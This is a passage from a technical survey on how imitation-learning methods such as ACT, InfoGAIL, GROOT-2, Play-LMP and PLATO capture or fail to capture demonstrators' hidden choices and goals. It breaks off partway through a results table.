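Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, examined ACT's latent code directly. ACT predicts 100 successive actions at once, and its inventors describe the code as a style variable that captures differences between demonstrations. At β = 10, each nat of divergence adds 10 to the loss, while the reconstruction error in Kang's trained models was only about 0.09. If a student with an empty code has about the same loss, the ceiling C/β is about 0.009 nats, or roughly a hundredth of a bit.

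Another, simpler reason to expect a single mode is that ACT sets z to zero when the robot acts, instead of drawing it from the prior. The same observation then always produces the same actions, whatever the encoder has learned.

The original ACT paper had nevertheless reported that removing the encoder cut success from 35% to 2% on two simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Kang's reruns did not reproduce this drop. Over ten pairs of training runs on the original images, policies with the encoder did 3.3 percentage points better, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.0 to +13.6, so the encoder could still moderately help or harm performance. In another test, Kang fed the decoder random noise during training instead of the encoder's output. Success on a cube-passing task was 74.0%, compared with 74.4% with the encoder and 74.2% without it.

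Kang also recorded demonstrations from a scripted controller that made a choice the observation did not reveal at first. With a small enough penalty, or none, the code improved reconstruction of these demonstrations, so ACT's encoder can record a choice. Success did not improve in the low-penalty test, which is consistent with ACT ignoring the encoder when it acts.

### Diffusion and flow policies

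Diffusion policies and the related flow policies turn random noise directly into actions, so they have no encoder that could collapse. They are limited by how smooth that conversion is. If similar noise always gives similar actions, then some noise between the values that send a car left around an obstacle and those that send it right will send it into the obstacle.

Datres and colleagues prove that the number of modes that each receive more than a chosen probability is at most 1 plus a constant times L/Δ, where L is the fastest rate at which the action can change with the noise and Δ is the smallest distance between modes. Many widely separated modes therefore require a very steep conversion from noise to action or some wasted draws. On the two 16-mode tasks, they blended pairs of noise inputs that led to different modes, and around half of the blends gave invalid paths. *Immiscible Diffusion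 Policy* (2026) studies another difficulty, which is that diffusion policies can lose modes even when the demonstrations are evenly balanced. It reports that changing how training pairs noise with actions keeps the modes more even.

### Do real recordings contain such choices?

The low entropies that Datres and colleagues estimated for standard simulated benchmarks correspond to averages of 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation, so a code has little to record. For their tissue-grasping recordings, which had two true modes, they estimated 1.47 modes with sequences of 10 actions and 2.27 with sequences of 30. The longer sequences give the two grasps time to diverge.

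The tissue task also shows that we can learn little about the code from the success rate. The researchers recorded 90 demonstrations, half on each side of a sensitive spot that the robot must not grasp. Regression averaged the two grasps and landed on the forbidden spot in all 20 trials. A CVAE that used both sides succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. A mismatch-only policy that had collapsed to one side during training also succeeded in 17 of 20.

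The task didn't require a student to keep both options, but keeping them is useful for other purposes. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) mentions programs that draw many candidate actions and select the best, and planners that detect only at test time that one approach is blocked.

*Much Ado About Noising*, by Pan and colleagues, reports that flow policies beat regression on the few benchmark tasks that demand high precision, but the benchmark comparison doesn't show why. To test whether hidden choices were responsible, the researchers recorded a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that each observation in the new dataset had exactly one action. Flow policies still beat regression on this dataset, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the human data.

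They conclude that multiple modes cannot explain the whole difference. That follows, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Hidden choices in the human data may account for some of that 12-point reduction, although recordings of a trained policy may also be easier to imitate for unrelated reasons. Pan and colleagues attribute the flow policies' advantage to the combination of computing an action in several steps and adding noise during training. A two-step policy with both features performed about as well, even though it could not represent a distribution of actions.

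They also found that regression completed a set of kitchen chores in as wide a variety of orders as a flow policy did. A deterministic policy can do this by switching sharply between actions when the observation changes slightly. This makes it hard to tell whether the demonstrators made a choice at all. As *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality* points out, recordings never repeat an exact history of observations, so they can't show whether the demonstrator had several options in the same situation or one option that depended on tiny differences between situations. Estimating the number of modes therefore requires an assumption about how close two situations must be to count as the same.

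Researchers can remove this doubt by setting up the choice themselves. In *MARS Policy*'s (2026) real-robot tests, the robot could push either of two blocks from the same start. Before every demonstration, the team moved the arm to a random point and back to the start, so that its previous movement would influence the demonstration less. This gives a clean test of whether a policy keeps both options, and it removes the kind of clue that a student with memory might have used to predict the choice.

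### Multi-task data with the instruction removed

The low mode counts are easy to misread on datasets that contain many tasks. LIBERO, for example, is a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks with written instructions. Datres and colleagues estimate that it has 1.01 to 1.03 modes per situation, but their method compares only demonstrations with the same instruction. The result shows that people with the same stated goal moved alike, but it doesn't show how much the demonstrators would seem to disagree if the goal were hidden.

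Pan and colleagues also gave their students the instructions on LIBERO. On the LIBERO-Goal part, regression scored 94.6% and a flow policy 95.0%. They leave the extent of multimodality in multi-task data to future research.

In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a small robot policy on LIBERO-Goal with and without the instruction. The policy succeeded in 95.8% of trials with the instruction and 9.2% without. It did poorly without the instruction because all ten tasks use the same scene and objects and each goal is possible from the start (*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, 2026), so the image does not determine which goal applies. A student that picked a goal at random would be right one time in ten. If the ten goals are equally common, a code that replaced the instruction would need log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per episode.

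A benchmark can have many tasks and still lack this ambiguity. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for two-armed robots, removing the instruction slightly improved the same policy's success, because the policy could already identify the task from the scene. LIBERO's set of longer tasks is similar, since eight of its nine scenes are each used for only one task.

Students learn to use the instruction when they need it to identify the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested a trained policy by swapping its instruction for that of another task. The policy followed the new instruction on LIBERO-Goal, where nothing else indicates the task, but ignored it where the layout predicted the task. Even in an ambiguous scene, a student may be overconfident about the goal. *LangForce* (2026) found that a model with standard training predicted the key nouns of LIBERO-Goal instructions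 from the image with more confidence than was justified, given that the tasks share a scene.

These experiments show that multi-task recordings can contain several bits of goal information that the picture lacks, but not that a CVAE trained without the instructions would put those bits into its code.

### When the code copies the motion

A code can also carry a lot of information about the action without recording what the demonstrator chose. In the penalty formula, I(A; Z | S) measures everything the code reveals about the action, including the exact timing of a movement or a wobble of the hand.

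Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GROOT-2*, call this "mechanical imitation" and describe it as the opposite of posterior collapse. They train agents that take a video as an instruction. An encoder turns the video into a code, and a decoder chooses actions based on the code and what it has observed so far in its own environment. They hope the agent will do what the person in the video was trying to do.

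Cai and colleagues arrange possible codes along a scale,

R = reconstruction loss / (reconstruction loss + divergence).

Near R = 0, the code determines almost every action, and the decoder's output depends little on its surroundings. At R = 1, the code has collapsed. A useful code lies somewhere between, but the training loss may be similar across the whole range. For example, at the two-sided obstacle with β = 1, a decoder that assigns equal probability to left and right has a loss of 1 bit and needs no code. If the code records the side, the prediction loss falls to zero and the penalty rises to 1 bit. The total loss is the same, so training doesn't favor either solution.

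Their example comes from the video game Minecraft. A video shows a player walking forward underground and mining a diamond. An agent that has encoded the player's actions repeats them in a different cave and walks into lava, while one that has encoded the player's goal goes around the lava to the diamonds. In the original cave, the two agents would behave the same way.

This happened in practice on Language Table, a simulation in which a robot arm pushes blocks of different colors and shapes. GROOT-1, an earlier agent that learned from unlabeled recordings, followed video instructions in 8% of trials. It copied the arm's path in the video and ignored which blocks were involved. GROOT-2, which had text labels for half of its recordings, did so in 76%.

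The two agents differ in more than their labels, so the researchers also trained GROOT-2 without the part of the loss that uses labels. This version scored 10% and copied the arm's path, as GROOT-1 had. A moderate number of labels was enough to prevent this. With text instructions, success rose from 10% with no labels to 65% when a quarter of the recordings were labeled and 82% when half were. Labeling 80% raised it only to 83%.

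Removing the training on unlabeled recordings, which includes the penalty, also lowered success with text instructions from 82% to 12%. Cai and colleagues explain that an encoder trained without the penalty tends to store the sequence of actions, since this is the easiest way to reduce the reconstruction error.

Codes learned without labels were sometimes better than this. In Minecraft, GROOT-1 succeeded in 75% of planting tasks, close to GROOT-2's 77%. The gap was larger in hunting, at 28% against 48%, because GROOT-1 kept repeating the attack movement while GROOT-2 followed the animals. Copying movements may do less harm in planting because the target stays still. On Atari, codes learned without labels separated high-scoring from low-scoring play in three of four games, but only when the score difference was large.

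## What did InfoGAIL recover from unlabeled demonstrations?

InfoGAIL, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2017, draws a code at random, lets the student act on it for a whole episode, and rewards the student if another network can infer the code from the behavior. A CVAE, by contrast, gets its code from a recorded action. InfoGAIL extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which works quite differently from behavioral cloning.

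### Learning to fool a discriminator

GAIL trains two networks, a student and a discriminator, against each other. The student acts in a simulator and produces observation-action pairs. The discriminator receives some of these pairs mixed with pairs from the recordings, and it learns to output D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the student. The student's reward for each pair is −log D(s, a). With base-2 logarithms, the reward is 0.15 when D(s, a) is 90% and 1 when it is 50%. Reinforcement learning makes actions with higher rewards more likely, the discriminator retrains on the new behavior, and the cycle repeats.

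The student practices in the simulator, so it encounters the consequences of its own mistakes, unlike a student trained only on recordings. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on a simulated humanoid in which GAIL beat behavioral cloning, by the widest margin when there were few demonstrations. However, GAIL needs an environment where the student can practice.

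With the best possible discriminator, GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the student's pairs and the recorded ones. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. At the two-sided obstacle, a student that drives straight ahead scores 1 bit, because no demonstrator did that. A student that always goes left scores 0.31 bits, and one that picks a side at random scores 0. Squared error, by contrast, was lower for driving straight ahead than for always going left.

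In practice, adversarial training often falls short of this optimum and covers only some of the modes, a failure called mode collapse. In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) used GAIL to train a simulated two-legged walker on demonstrations of moving forward and backward at various speeds. The imitator mixed behaviors within an episode and showed far less variety than the demonstrations.

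### A reward for being guessable

InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, the code c, so that it becomes π(a | s, c). Each value of c is meant to reproduce one type of demonstrator. But Li and colleagues point out that GAIL could train a policy that ignores c and fails to separate the different behaviors. At the obstacle, for example, a policy that picks a side at random already matches the recordings perfectly, whether or not c determines the side. Li and colleagues therefore changed the objective.

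Their remedy is to reward mutual information between the code and the trajectory τ, which is the sequence of observations and actions in an episode. Calculating it exactly would require the true posterior P(c | τ), so they train a network Q to approximate it and use

L(π, Q) = H(c) + average of log Q(c | τ) ≤ I(c; τ).

As with a student's prediction loss, errors in Q can only increase the average of −log Q(c | τ), so L equals the mutual information minus Q's divergence from the true posterior. For two equally likely codes, H(c) is 1 bit. L is then 0 if Q always assigns 50% probability to the code in use, 0.85 bits if it always assigns 90%, and 1 bit if it always assigns 100%.

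In the full objective, the policy and Q minimize, and the discriminator maximizes,

E_student[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁ L(π, Q) − λ₂ H(π).

Each E is an average over pairs from the source named in the subscript, H(π) measures the randomness of the student's actions, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the researchers choose. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a code for each episode from a fixed prior p(c), and run the student with that code until the episode ends.
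2. Sample pairs from these episodes and an equal number from the recordings.
3. Adjust D to distinguish the student's pairs from the recorded ones.
4. Adjust Q to give more probability to the codes that produced the student's pairs.
5. Adjust the policy, by reinforcement learning, to fool D and to make its code easier for Q to guess.

The reward for guessability would by itself encourage any recognizable signal, such as twitching the steering wheel whenever c = 1. The discriminator discourages signals that do not occur in the recordings. Together, they favor differences that the demonstrators also show, but no particular one. If drivers vary in both side and speed, a two-valued code can convey its full 1 bit by encoding either.

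Q trains only on the student's own episodes, for which the program knows the code. After training, Q can estimate which code would have produced each recording. Q therefore does the inference in InfoGAIL. The student receives its code at the start and never has to estimate anything from the history.

Li and colleagues conditioned Q on single observation-action pairs instead of whole trajectories to save computation. The bound remains valid because part of an episode can't contain more information about the code than the whole episode. But Q loses the evidence that builds up over time, as it did with the tiles in the corridor example.

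### Circles, turns and passes

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, a point moves across a plane at constant speed. The demonstrations trace three different circle-like paths, and the student chooses a direction at each step based on the last five positions. Behavioral cloning drifted away from the paths as its errors accumulated. GAIL drew circles but didn't separate the three types, while InfoGAIL produced a different type for each of its three codes.

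This comparison isolates the effect of the added reward, because the GAIL student had the same network, received the same random code, and learned from equally varied demonstrations. For adversarial imitation, then, varied demonstrations were not enough to make the student use its code.

The other experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with camera images as input. In one task the human driver took a bend in the inner or outer lane, and in the other the driver passed another car on the left or right. Each task had 80 recordings of 100 frames, and the code had two equally likely values. The students started from a policy trained by behavioral cloning and received a constant extra reward for every step they stayed on the road without crashing.

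Early in training, the InfoGAIL student often crashed and drove much the same way under both codes. The paths gradually separated, and by the end, with a few exceptions, the code determined whether the car used the inner or outer lane, or whether it passed on the left or right.

In the passing task, the GAIL student overtook on the right and then, once past the other car, swung abruptly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this mistake to the discriminator, which scores each state-action pair separately. The student can therefore match most of the recorded pairs by combining parts of a left pass and a right pass in one trip that no human would make.

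On the human recordings of the passing task, Q assigned 81.9% of the observation-action pairs to the correct side, although neither Q nor the student was trained with labels. K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 55.4%, and a method based on principal component analysis reached 61.7%. A convolutional network trained with the correct labels reached 90.8%. On the turning task, Q classified almost all the pairs correctly.

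If left and right passes are equally common, Q's accuracy of 81.9% means that its output carries at least 0.32 of the 1 bit needed to identify the side. Some of Q's errors are probably unavoidable, because a driver who has not yet committed to a side may look the same either way. A classifier that guessed on 18% of the frames and got the rest right would score about 91%, roughly what the supervised network achieved. But that network's higher accuracy shows that the frames contained more information about the side than Q extracted.

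For the turning task, the researchers also tried a code that never occurred in training. The codes for the two lanes were [1, 0] and [0, 1], and the blend [0.5, 0.5] produced a path between the lanes. They take this as a sign of some generalization to unseen cases. However, this is only one blend on one task, where the car could safely drive between the two demonstrated paths. In the passing task, the corresponding path would lead into the back of the other car.

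The paper also reports how far various students drove before crashing. The full version drove 1,227 units, farther than the human driver's 1,204. These runs used no latent code, so they are evidence for the other training improvements, not for the recovery of hidden structure. The students received an extra reward for speed, which may be why the full version drove farther than the human.

### Lanes, sides and targets

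InfoGAIL found structure in these recordings, but its designers had already specified much of it. They set the number of codes to match the number of behaviors and fixed how often each code would occur. The model still had to learn which behaviors belonged together.

The structure InfoGAIL recovered also mostly reflected how people drove, since drivers usually have the same goal whichever side or lane they choose. Demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for different objects would come closer to testing whether an imitator infers goals.

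Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) ran such a test in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. They had developed almost the same objective as InfoGAIL at the same time, based on the idea that a policy should be varied overall but predictable once it has received its "intention". They trained a policy for a simulated two-joint arm on shuffled observation-action pairs, with no record of which pairs belonged to the same episode.

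With two targets in the scene, a student trained without the added reward reached for only one of them, whatever code it was given. With the reward, each code led the student to a different target, whether there were two targets or four. With a continuous code, which does not require anyone to specify the number of targets, the student reached for both targets in the two-target scene but only two in the four-target scene.

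The researchers then gave the student two codes and demonstrations of a single target, all reaching it the same way. They thinned out the demonstration data to make a second path easier to learn, and the student learned to reach the target along a different path for each code. So the objective that had separated the targets also produced two ways of reaching when there was only one target.

Later comparisons have been less favorable to InfoGAIL. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the circles experiment and scored each student by how well it followed the correct circle. InfoGAIL averaged 766, against 998 for the demonstrator. They also used a simulated arm whose demonstrator reached for a new random point in every episode. The points InfoGAIL's student reached had an estimated entropy of 0.27 nats, compared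 with 2.18 for the demonstrator's, which corresponds to spreading over roughly a seventh of the demonstrator's volume.

Their own method did much better, scoring 992 on the circles and 2.05 nats on the reaching task. It needed neither a discriminator nor a reward for guessability. For each demonstration, it tries many codes, keeps the one with which the network reproduces the recorded actions most accurately, and trains the network with that code. The code must stay the same throughout the demonstration.

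This limits what one can conclude from InfoGAIL's need for an extra reward. GAIL's student can match the demonstrations without using its code, but a student that outputs a single action and trains on squared error cannot. At the two-sided obstacle, a code that records the side would reduce this second student's error to zero, so the ordinary imitation loss gives it an incentive to use the code. Unlike in a CVAE, there is no penalty for storing information in the code. The variety in the demonstrations was therefore enough to make this student use its code without an extra reward.

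### What happens when the number of codes is wrong?

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested Ess-InfoGAIL, a descendant of InfoGAIL that uses labels for a small number of demonstrations. In two of their tasks, the hidden goal was a position. An arm moves its tip to one of six positions in Reacher and pushes a cylinder to one of six in Pusher. The researchers removed the goal position from the observations.

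They compared the method's grouping of the demonstrations with the true grouping by target, using a version of mutual information scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the highest score possible when all the codes are equally common.

| Number of codes | Reacher | Pusher | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

With three codes, the Pusher score was close to the highest possible, and it was low mostly because three codes can't distinguish six targets. Twelve codes caused a more serious problem, because the grouping was much worse than if each target had been split cleanly between two codes. The student's performance at the task also collapsed when there were too few or too many codes.

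The 0.90 on Pusher shows that codes of this kind can match goals quite closely, given the right number of codes and a few labels. But each of the six targets had its own demonstrator, a policy trained to reach it. Distinguishing the targets was therefore the same task as distinguishing the policies, and a code could have reflected a habit of one policy rather than its goal.

Mone and colleagues instead group demonstrations by similarity of movement, without setting the number of groups in advance, and then learn a reward for each group. On Reacher, their method found twelve groups instead of six because the arm can reach most positions with its elbow bent either way, and the method separated the two. Its score of 0.84 is the highest possible with twelve groups, as one would expect if it identified every target and then split each target's demonstrations in half.

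The rewards it learned also mixed the target with the elbow position. The true reward depended only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, but a reward learned from one group also penalized the other elbow position. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match to the true reward, the separate rewards averaged 0.71. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target improved this to 0.54, but the researchers had to know which two groups shared a target to do this.

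### From one code per episode to descriptions in words

Wang and colleagues, working at about the same time, avoided another of InfoGAIL's limits, the need to choose a number of types. Their encoder turns a whole demonstration into a continuous code, which both the policy and the discriminator receive. After a simulated arm had learned to reach many positions, a code halfway between those of two demonstrations moved it to a position in between. On the walker, the codes grouped the demonstrations by speed, although nearby codes also tended to correspond to similar styles of movement.

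*Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma et al., 2018) lets the code change during an episode to represent steps of a longer task. If Q reads the complete trajectory, its estimate of the current step depends on actions that haven't happened yet, so the student can't use it while acting. The paper therefore replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only information from the trajectory so far. A common objection to InfoGAIL, still raised in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025), is that its code stays fixed even though people's intentions can change partway through a task.

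Both halves of InfoGAIL have since developed separately. Researchers now use adversarial imitation with a skill code to learn large collections of movements from recordings of people. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) traces a line of such methods. One system suffered from mode collapse, and its successor reduced the problem by also giving the discriminator the code, much as Wang and colleagues had done. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) looks for distinct behaviors in trained diffusion policies by searching the random noise from which they generate actions. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, instead groups demonstrations by the reward functions that could have produced them, and uses the groups to predict the decisions of people working with a tutoring program.

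*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) goes further by replacing the arbitrary code with language. Its method, MIMIC, shows a vision-language model eight recordings at a time and prompts it to describe the thoughts that distinguish the behavior in each. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, and a diffusion policy learns to choose actions from the observation and these numbers. A CVAE learns to generate similar numbers from the last few images, so the student can produce its own "inner speech" at regular intervals while acting. A user can also give the student a written description to start with.

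In a task where a robot arm lines up a box, the same diffusion policy without descriptions succeeded in 66% of trials. MIMIC succeeded in 80% with the settings that gave the most successes and in 72% with the settings that gave the most variety. With the latter settings, the variety score rose from 0.47 to 0.61. In the cooking game Overcooked, where the student works with a simulated human partner, the average joint reward in one kitchen rose from 116 to 152.

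No person labeled these recordings, but the descriptions draw on what the vision-language model had already learned about human behavior. If they mention a goal, the imitator did not discover it from the demonstrations alone. In the box task, the descriptions are also mostly about how to handle the box. One is an instruction to grip it from the right and turn it counterclockwise. The goal of lining up the box is the same in every recording.

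Trivedi and colleagues tested whether the student follows such descriptions by having GPT-4o rate the match between description and behavior from 1 to 5. Average ratings were around 4, including for descriptions of recordings held out from training. The researchers compared ratings across different intervals between updates but did not compare correct descriptions with wrong ones, so it is hard to say how much of the match came from the descriptions.

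In another test, they replaced the descriptions with other signals. The descriptions worked best, and codes from K-means clustering of the demonstrations worked worst. Even a random vector improved on the plain diffusion policy, so at least some of MIMIC's advantage may not depend on what the descriptions mean.

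## What does a student learn from unlabeled play?

Most of the recordings so far had a single goal from start to finish, even if nobody had written it down. Play data consists of continuous recordings of a person operating a robot out of curiosity, in which one goal follows another without a marker between them. For *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) recorded about seven hours of play in a simulated room, where a robot arm stood at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and a block. In one stretch, the operator picked up an object, pushed it around, used it to push the door to the left, dropped it inside the cabinet and then dropped it off the table.

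Play is easy to record because nobody has to define tasks, cut the recording into pieces or reset the room between attempts. To measure how varied it is, Lynch and colleagues divided the block's position and orientation, and the positions of the door, drawer and buttons, into ten intervals each and counted the distinct combinations that occurred. For the same recording time, play covered 4.2 times as many combinations as demonstrations of 18 set tasks and 14.4 times as many as random movements.

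They also propose that an operator produces play by looking at the current state of the room, picturing a goal state, picking one of the ways to reach it and carrying it out. If a ball lies next to a cup, the operator might picture the ball in the cup and then place it there, toss it in or bounce it in. The recording contains neither the pictured state nor the alternatives, so on this account each stretch of play has two hidden causes, a goal and a way of reaching it.

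### Using the last state as the goal

Lynch and colleagues get goal labels from the recording itself. They cut out a random window, typically 32 steps at 30 steps per second, or about one second. They treat its last state, called a hindsight goal, as the state the operator intended to reach.

For example, a window might begin with the gripper at an open drawer and end with the drawer shut. The training example then uses the open drawer as the starting state, the shut drawer as the goal, and the recorded actions as the right way to get from one to the other. No one has to label the goal. Since a window can start at almost any step, seven hours of play contain roughly 750,000 windows of a given length.

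Their simpler method, Play-GCBC (play-supervised goal-conditioned behavioral cloning), is ordinary behavioral cloning with the goal as an extra input. Its loss is the average over the window of

−log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g),

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the recorded action and s_g the last state of the window.

Even when the student knows the goal, several actions can be valid. For example, placing, tossing and bouncing a ball can all lead from the same first state to the same last state.

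### Adding a plan

Play-LMP, where LMP stands for latent motor plans, adds a latent variable z for the way of reaching the goal. It is a conditional variational autoencoder of the kind described earlier, with three parts:

- The plan recognition network reads the whole window τ and outputs a distribution q(z | τ) over plans.
- The plan proposal network receives only the first state s_c and the last state s_g, and outputs its own distribution p(z | s_c, s_g).
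- The policy receives the current state, the goal and a plan, and outputs the next action.

During training, the program draws the plan from the recognition network, and the policy tries to reproduce the recorded actions with it. The loss is

average of −log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g, z) + β · D(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z | s_c, s_g)).

The second term trains the proposal network to give high probability to the plans that the recognition network inferred from actual play. Lynch and colleagues report that a β below 1 was enough to prevent posterior collapse.

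When the student acts, there is no finished window to recognize, so the researchers discard the recognition network. A user supplies the goal, such as a picture of the desk with the drawer shut. The proposal network outputs a distribution of plans for reaching it, and the program samples one. The policy follows that plan for about a second, then the program samples a new one based on the new state and the same goal.

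### What is left to infer

The student therefore receives a goal both in training and at test time, so it never has to infer one from the demonstrator's earlier behavior. For example, if the operator chooses among eight equally common goals and then between two equally common ways of reaching the chosen one, the operator's behavior contains 4 bits of choice, 3 for the goal and 1 for the way of reaching it. If the last state always reveals the goal, the policy gets the 3 bits from that state, and only 1 bit remains for the plan.

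The plan may still contain information about the goal. Here, the information part of the penalty is I(τ; Z | s_c, s_g), which measures only the information the plan adds to the first and last states. The proposal network receives the goal and can predict any part of the plan that depends only on those two states. Storing the goal in the plan therefore need not increase the penalty, but it gives the policy no new information.

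In the best-known finding about Play-LMP's plans, Lynch and colleagues encoded 512 random windows of play and held-out demonstrations of the 18 tasks, then plotted the plans in two dimensions. Some regions corresponded to handling the drawer and others to pressing buttons, although training had used no task labels. They conclude that the method discovers task semantics. However, the recognition network reads the whole window, including the state that serves as the goal, and movements at the same drawer look alike, so the groups could reflect the goal, the object or the movement.

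Using short windows makes inferring the operator's final goal even less useful. A student that knows where the arm starts and ends in a one-second window has few possible paths to choose from. Knowing that the operator meant to put the block in the drawer five seconds later would hardly improve its prediction of the path.

### Eighteen tasks in the same room

For comparison, Lynch and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer, pressing a particular button or rotating the block, and trained a separate behavioral cloning policy for each task. The single Play-LMP policy, trained without task demonstrations, succeeded in 85.5% of trials on average, compared with 70.3% for the 18 single-task policies. In these trials, the policies received the exact positions of all objects. Play-LMP also did better when they received camera images instead.

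With 30 minutes of play, Play-LMP averaged 71.8%, 1.5 points more than the specialists. That lead is too small to mean much, since each average is based on about 20 trials per task. But the specialists had about 90 minutes of demonstrations in total, so play was at least as useful per minute.

In the test, the student also had to reach goals somewhat farther away than its typical training goals, and it usually had to redraw its plan several times to reach them. The 1,800 demonstrations took about an hour and a half, or three seconds each, while the training windows averaged about one second.

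Students trained on play coped better than the specialists when the researchers moved the arm's starting position. They also tried again after failing. One Play-LMP student needed three attempts to close the sliding door, and another knocked over a block and then picked it up. Lynch and colleagues saw no such behavior in the specialists. They suggest that play teaches recovery because operators also drop things and pick them up again while playing, whereas expert demonstrations leave out mishaps.

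A student that retries doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own, because it receives the goal state at every step. As long as the door is open and the goal state shows it closed, the input resembles windows in which an operator closed the door, so the student can keep pushing without any memory of the goal.

All 18 tasks took place in the room where the researchers had recorded the play. The tasks were unlabeled but not new, since operators had opened the drawer and moved the block many times in the training data. Lynch and colleagues expect success on combinations of current state and goal close to those in the recordings. They leave open whether a student that learned from play in the living room could work in the kitchen. They also assume that the operator doesn't play with only one object.

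### When the last state is not what the operator wanted

A hindsight goal is always a state that the recorded actions reached, but it may not match the operator's intention. Suppose someone reaches for a block, grasps it, carries it to the drawer and lets go. A one-second window from the reach ends with the block still on the table, so its label doesn't show that the operator meant to put the block in the drawer.

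*PLATO* (Belkhale and Sadigh, 2022) describes this as a failure to link behavior to the goal that caused it. No fixed window length suits both quick and slow tasks. A window that is too short can end before any object has moved, and one that is too long can run into the operator's next task, whose outcome then becomes the label for the previous one.

The problem is worse in their experiments because they define a goal by the objects alone. A user can say where the block should end up but usually doesn't know where the arm should be at that point. When the arm is only reaching, the objects are in the same state at the start and in the goal. Lynch and colleagues' image-based students had more information, since a camera image normally shows the arm too.

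PLATO uses contact to find better labels. A contact signal divides the recording into periods when the robot is touching something and the periods before and after. The goal is a state of the objects taken from the end of the contact or shortly afterward, for instance while a pushed block is still sliding. The recognition network encodes only the contact period, but the policy must also use the same plan and goal to reproduce the reach before it. The proposal network receives information about the objects but not the arm.

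Belkhale and Sadigh tested this in a two-dimensional world with blocks to push, pull, lift, tip and rotate. They used play from scripted programs and from a person. The table gives average success over their seven tasks.

| Student | Scripted play | Human play |
|---|---|---|
| Play-GCBC | 52% | 40% |
| Play-LMP | 55% | 45% |
| PLATO, but with the arm's position given to the proposal network | 58% | – |
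| PLATO | 83% | 71% |

PLATO was clearly better, but better goal labels alone do not seem to have been enough. The student in the third row had the contact-based labels and did only slightly better than Play-LMP. Belkhale and Sadigh suspect that its proposals relied too heavily on the arm's position and became unreliable when the arm strayed from the recorded paths. They did not test Play-GCBC with contact-based goals, which would have shown more directly how much the labels matter.

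The human play was also less free than the name implies. One practiced user produced it after seeing the test tasks and being told to spend about equal time on each, though the user could also do other things.

In a simulated room with a drawer, a cabinet and a block, PLATO always succeeded at both opening and closing the drawer. Play-LMP averaged 65% on one of these tasks and 27% on the other. PLATO did much worse on tasks that the recordings showed less often, succeeding in 12% of attempts to take an object out of the cabinet. On a real robot, a PLATO student trained entirely in simulation completed 35 of 40 pushes, compared with 29 for Play-LMP.

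PLATO's improved labels come from its designers' assumption that people act in order to change objects and that the change they want is complete when contact ends. This is often true, but when someone opens a drawer to put a block inside, PLATO labels the two actions with separate, unconnected goals. The student didn't work out the operator's goal in either case.

Failed attempts cause a different error. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that hindsight labeling treats every attempt as a success at something and ignores any mismatch with the original goal. In play, nobody recorded the original goal, so the mismatch can't be detected. Belkhale and Sadigh estimate that their user's attempts to rotate a block onto its side succeeded about 70% of the time. Hindsight labeling would mark the results of the failed attempts as intended. A student can still learn how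 blocks move from these attempts, but the labels are a poor record of what the person wanted.

Even after a successful attempt, the last state contains too much. Someone who puts a cube in a particular place probably doesn't care about the final angle of the robot's elbow. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, therefore add a query q, a list of zeros and ones marking which variables count. Reaching a reference state g then means reaching any state in the set

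G(g, q) = {s′ : s′ matches g wherever q is 1}.

The recording can't determine q. If 11 variables describe the objects, as in Lynch and colleagues' coverage count, one final state fits 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 goals of this kind. The operator may have wanted the block in that position, the drawer open, both, or any other combination.

Vélez García and colleagues train with many different queries and let the user choose one at test time. When they added this to five learning methods, including behavioral cloning, average success on simulated manipulation tasks rose from 24.5% to 55.0%. Students whose training goals contained only the variables that mattered in the test reached 60.6%. In simple mazes, where the state contains little besides the position to reach, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%. The improvement therefore seems to come from ignoring irrelevant variables, but a person still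 has to specify which ones are relevant.

### Goals as future camera images

*From Play to Policy* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps hindsight goals but drops the plan. Its conditional behavior transformer, C-BeT, receives a short sequence of recent observations and a later one from the same recording. It sorts actions into groups, predicts a probability for each group and then adjusts the action within the chosen group, so it can represent several ways of reaching the same goal.

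Cui and colleagues compared it with other methods on three simulated benchmarks. The maximum score is 1 on each of the first two. The score on the third is the number of requested kitchen tasks completed, out of four.

| Student | Driving | Pushing blocks | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play-LMP | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
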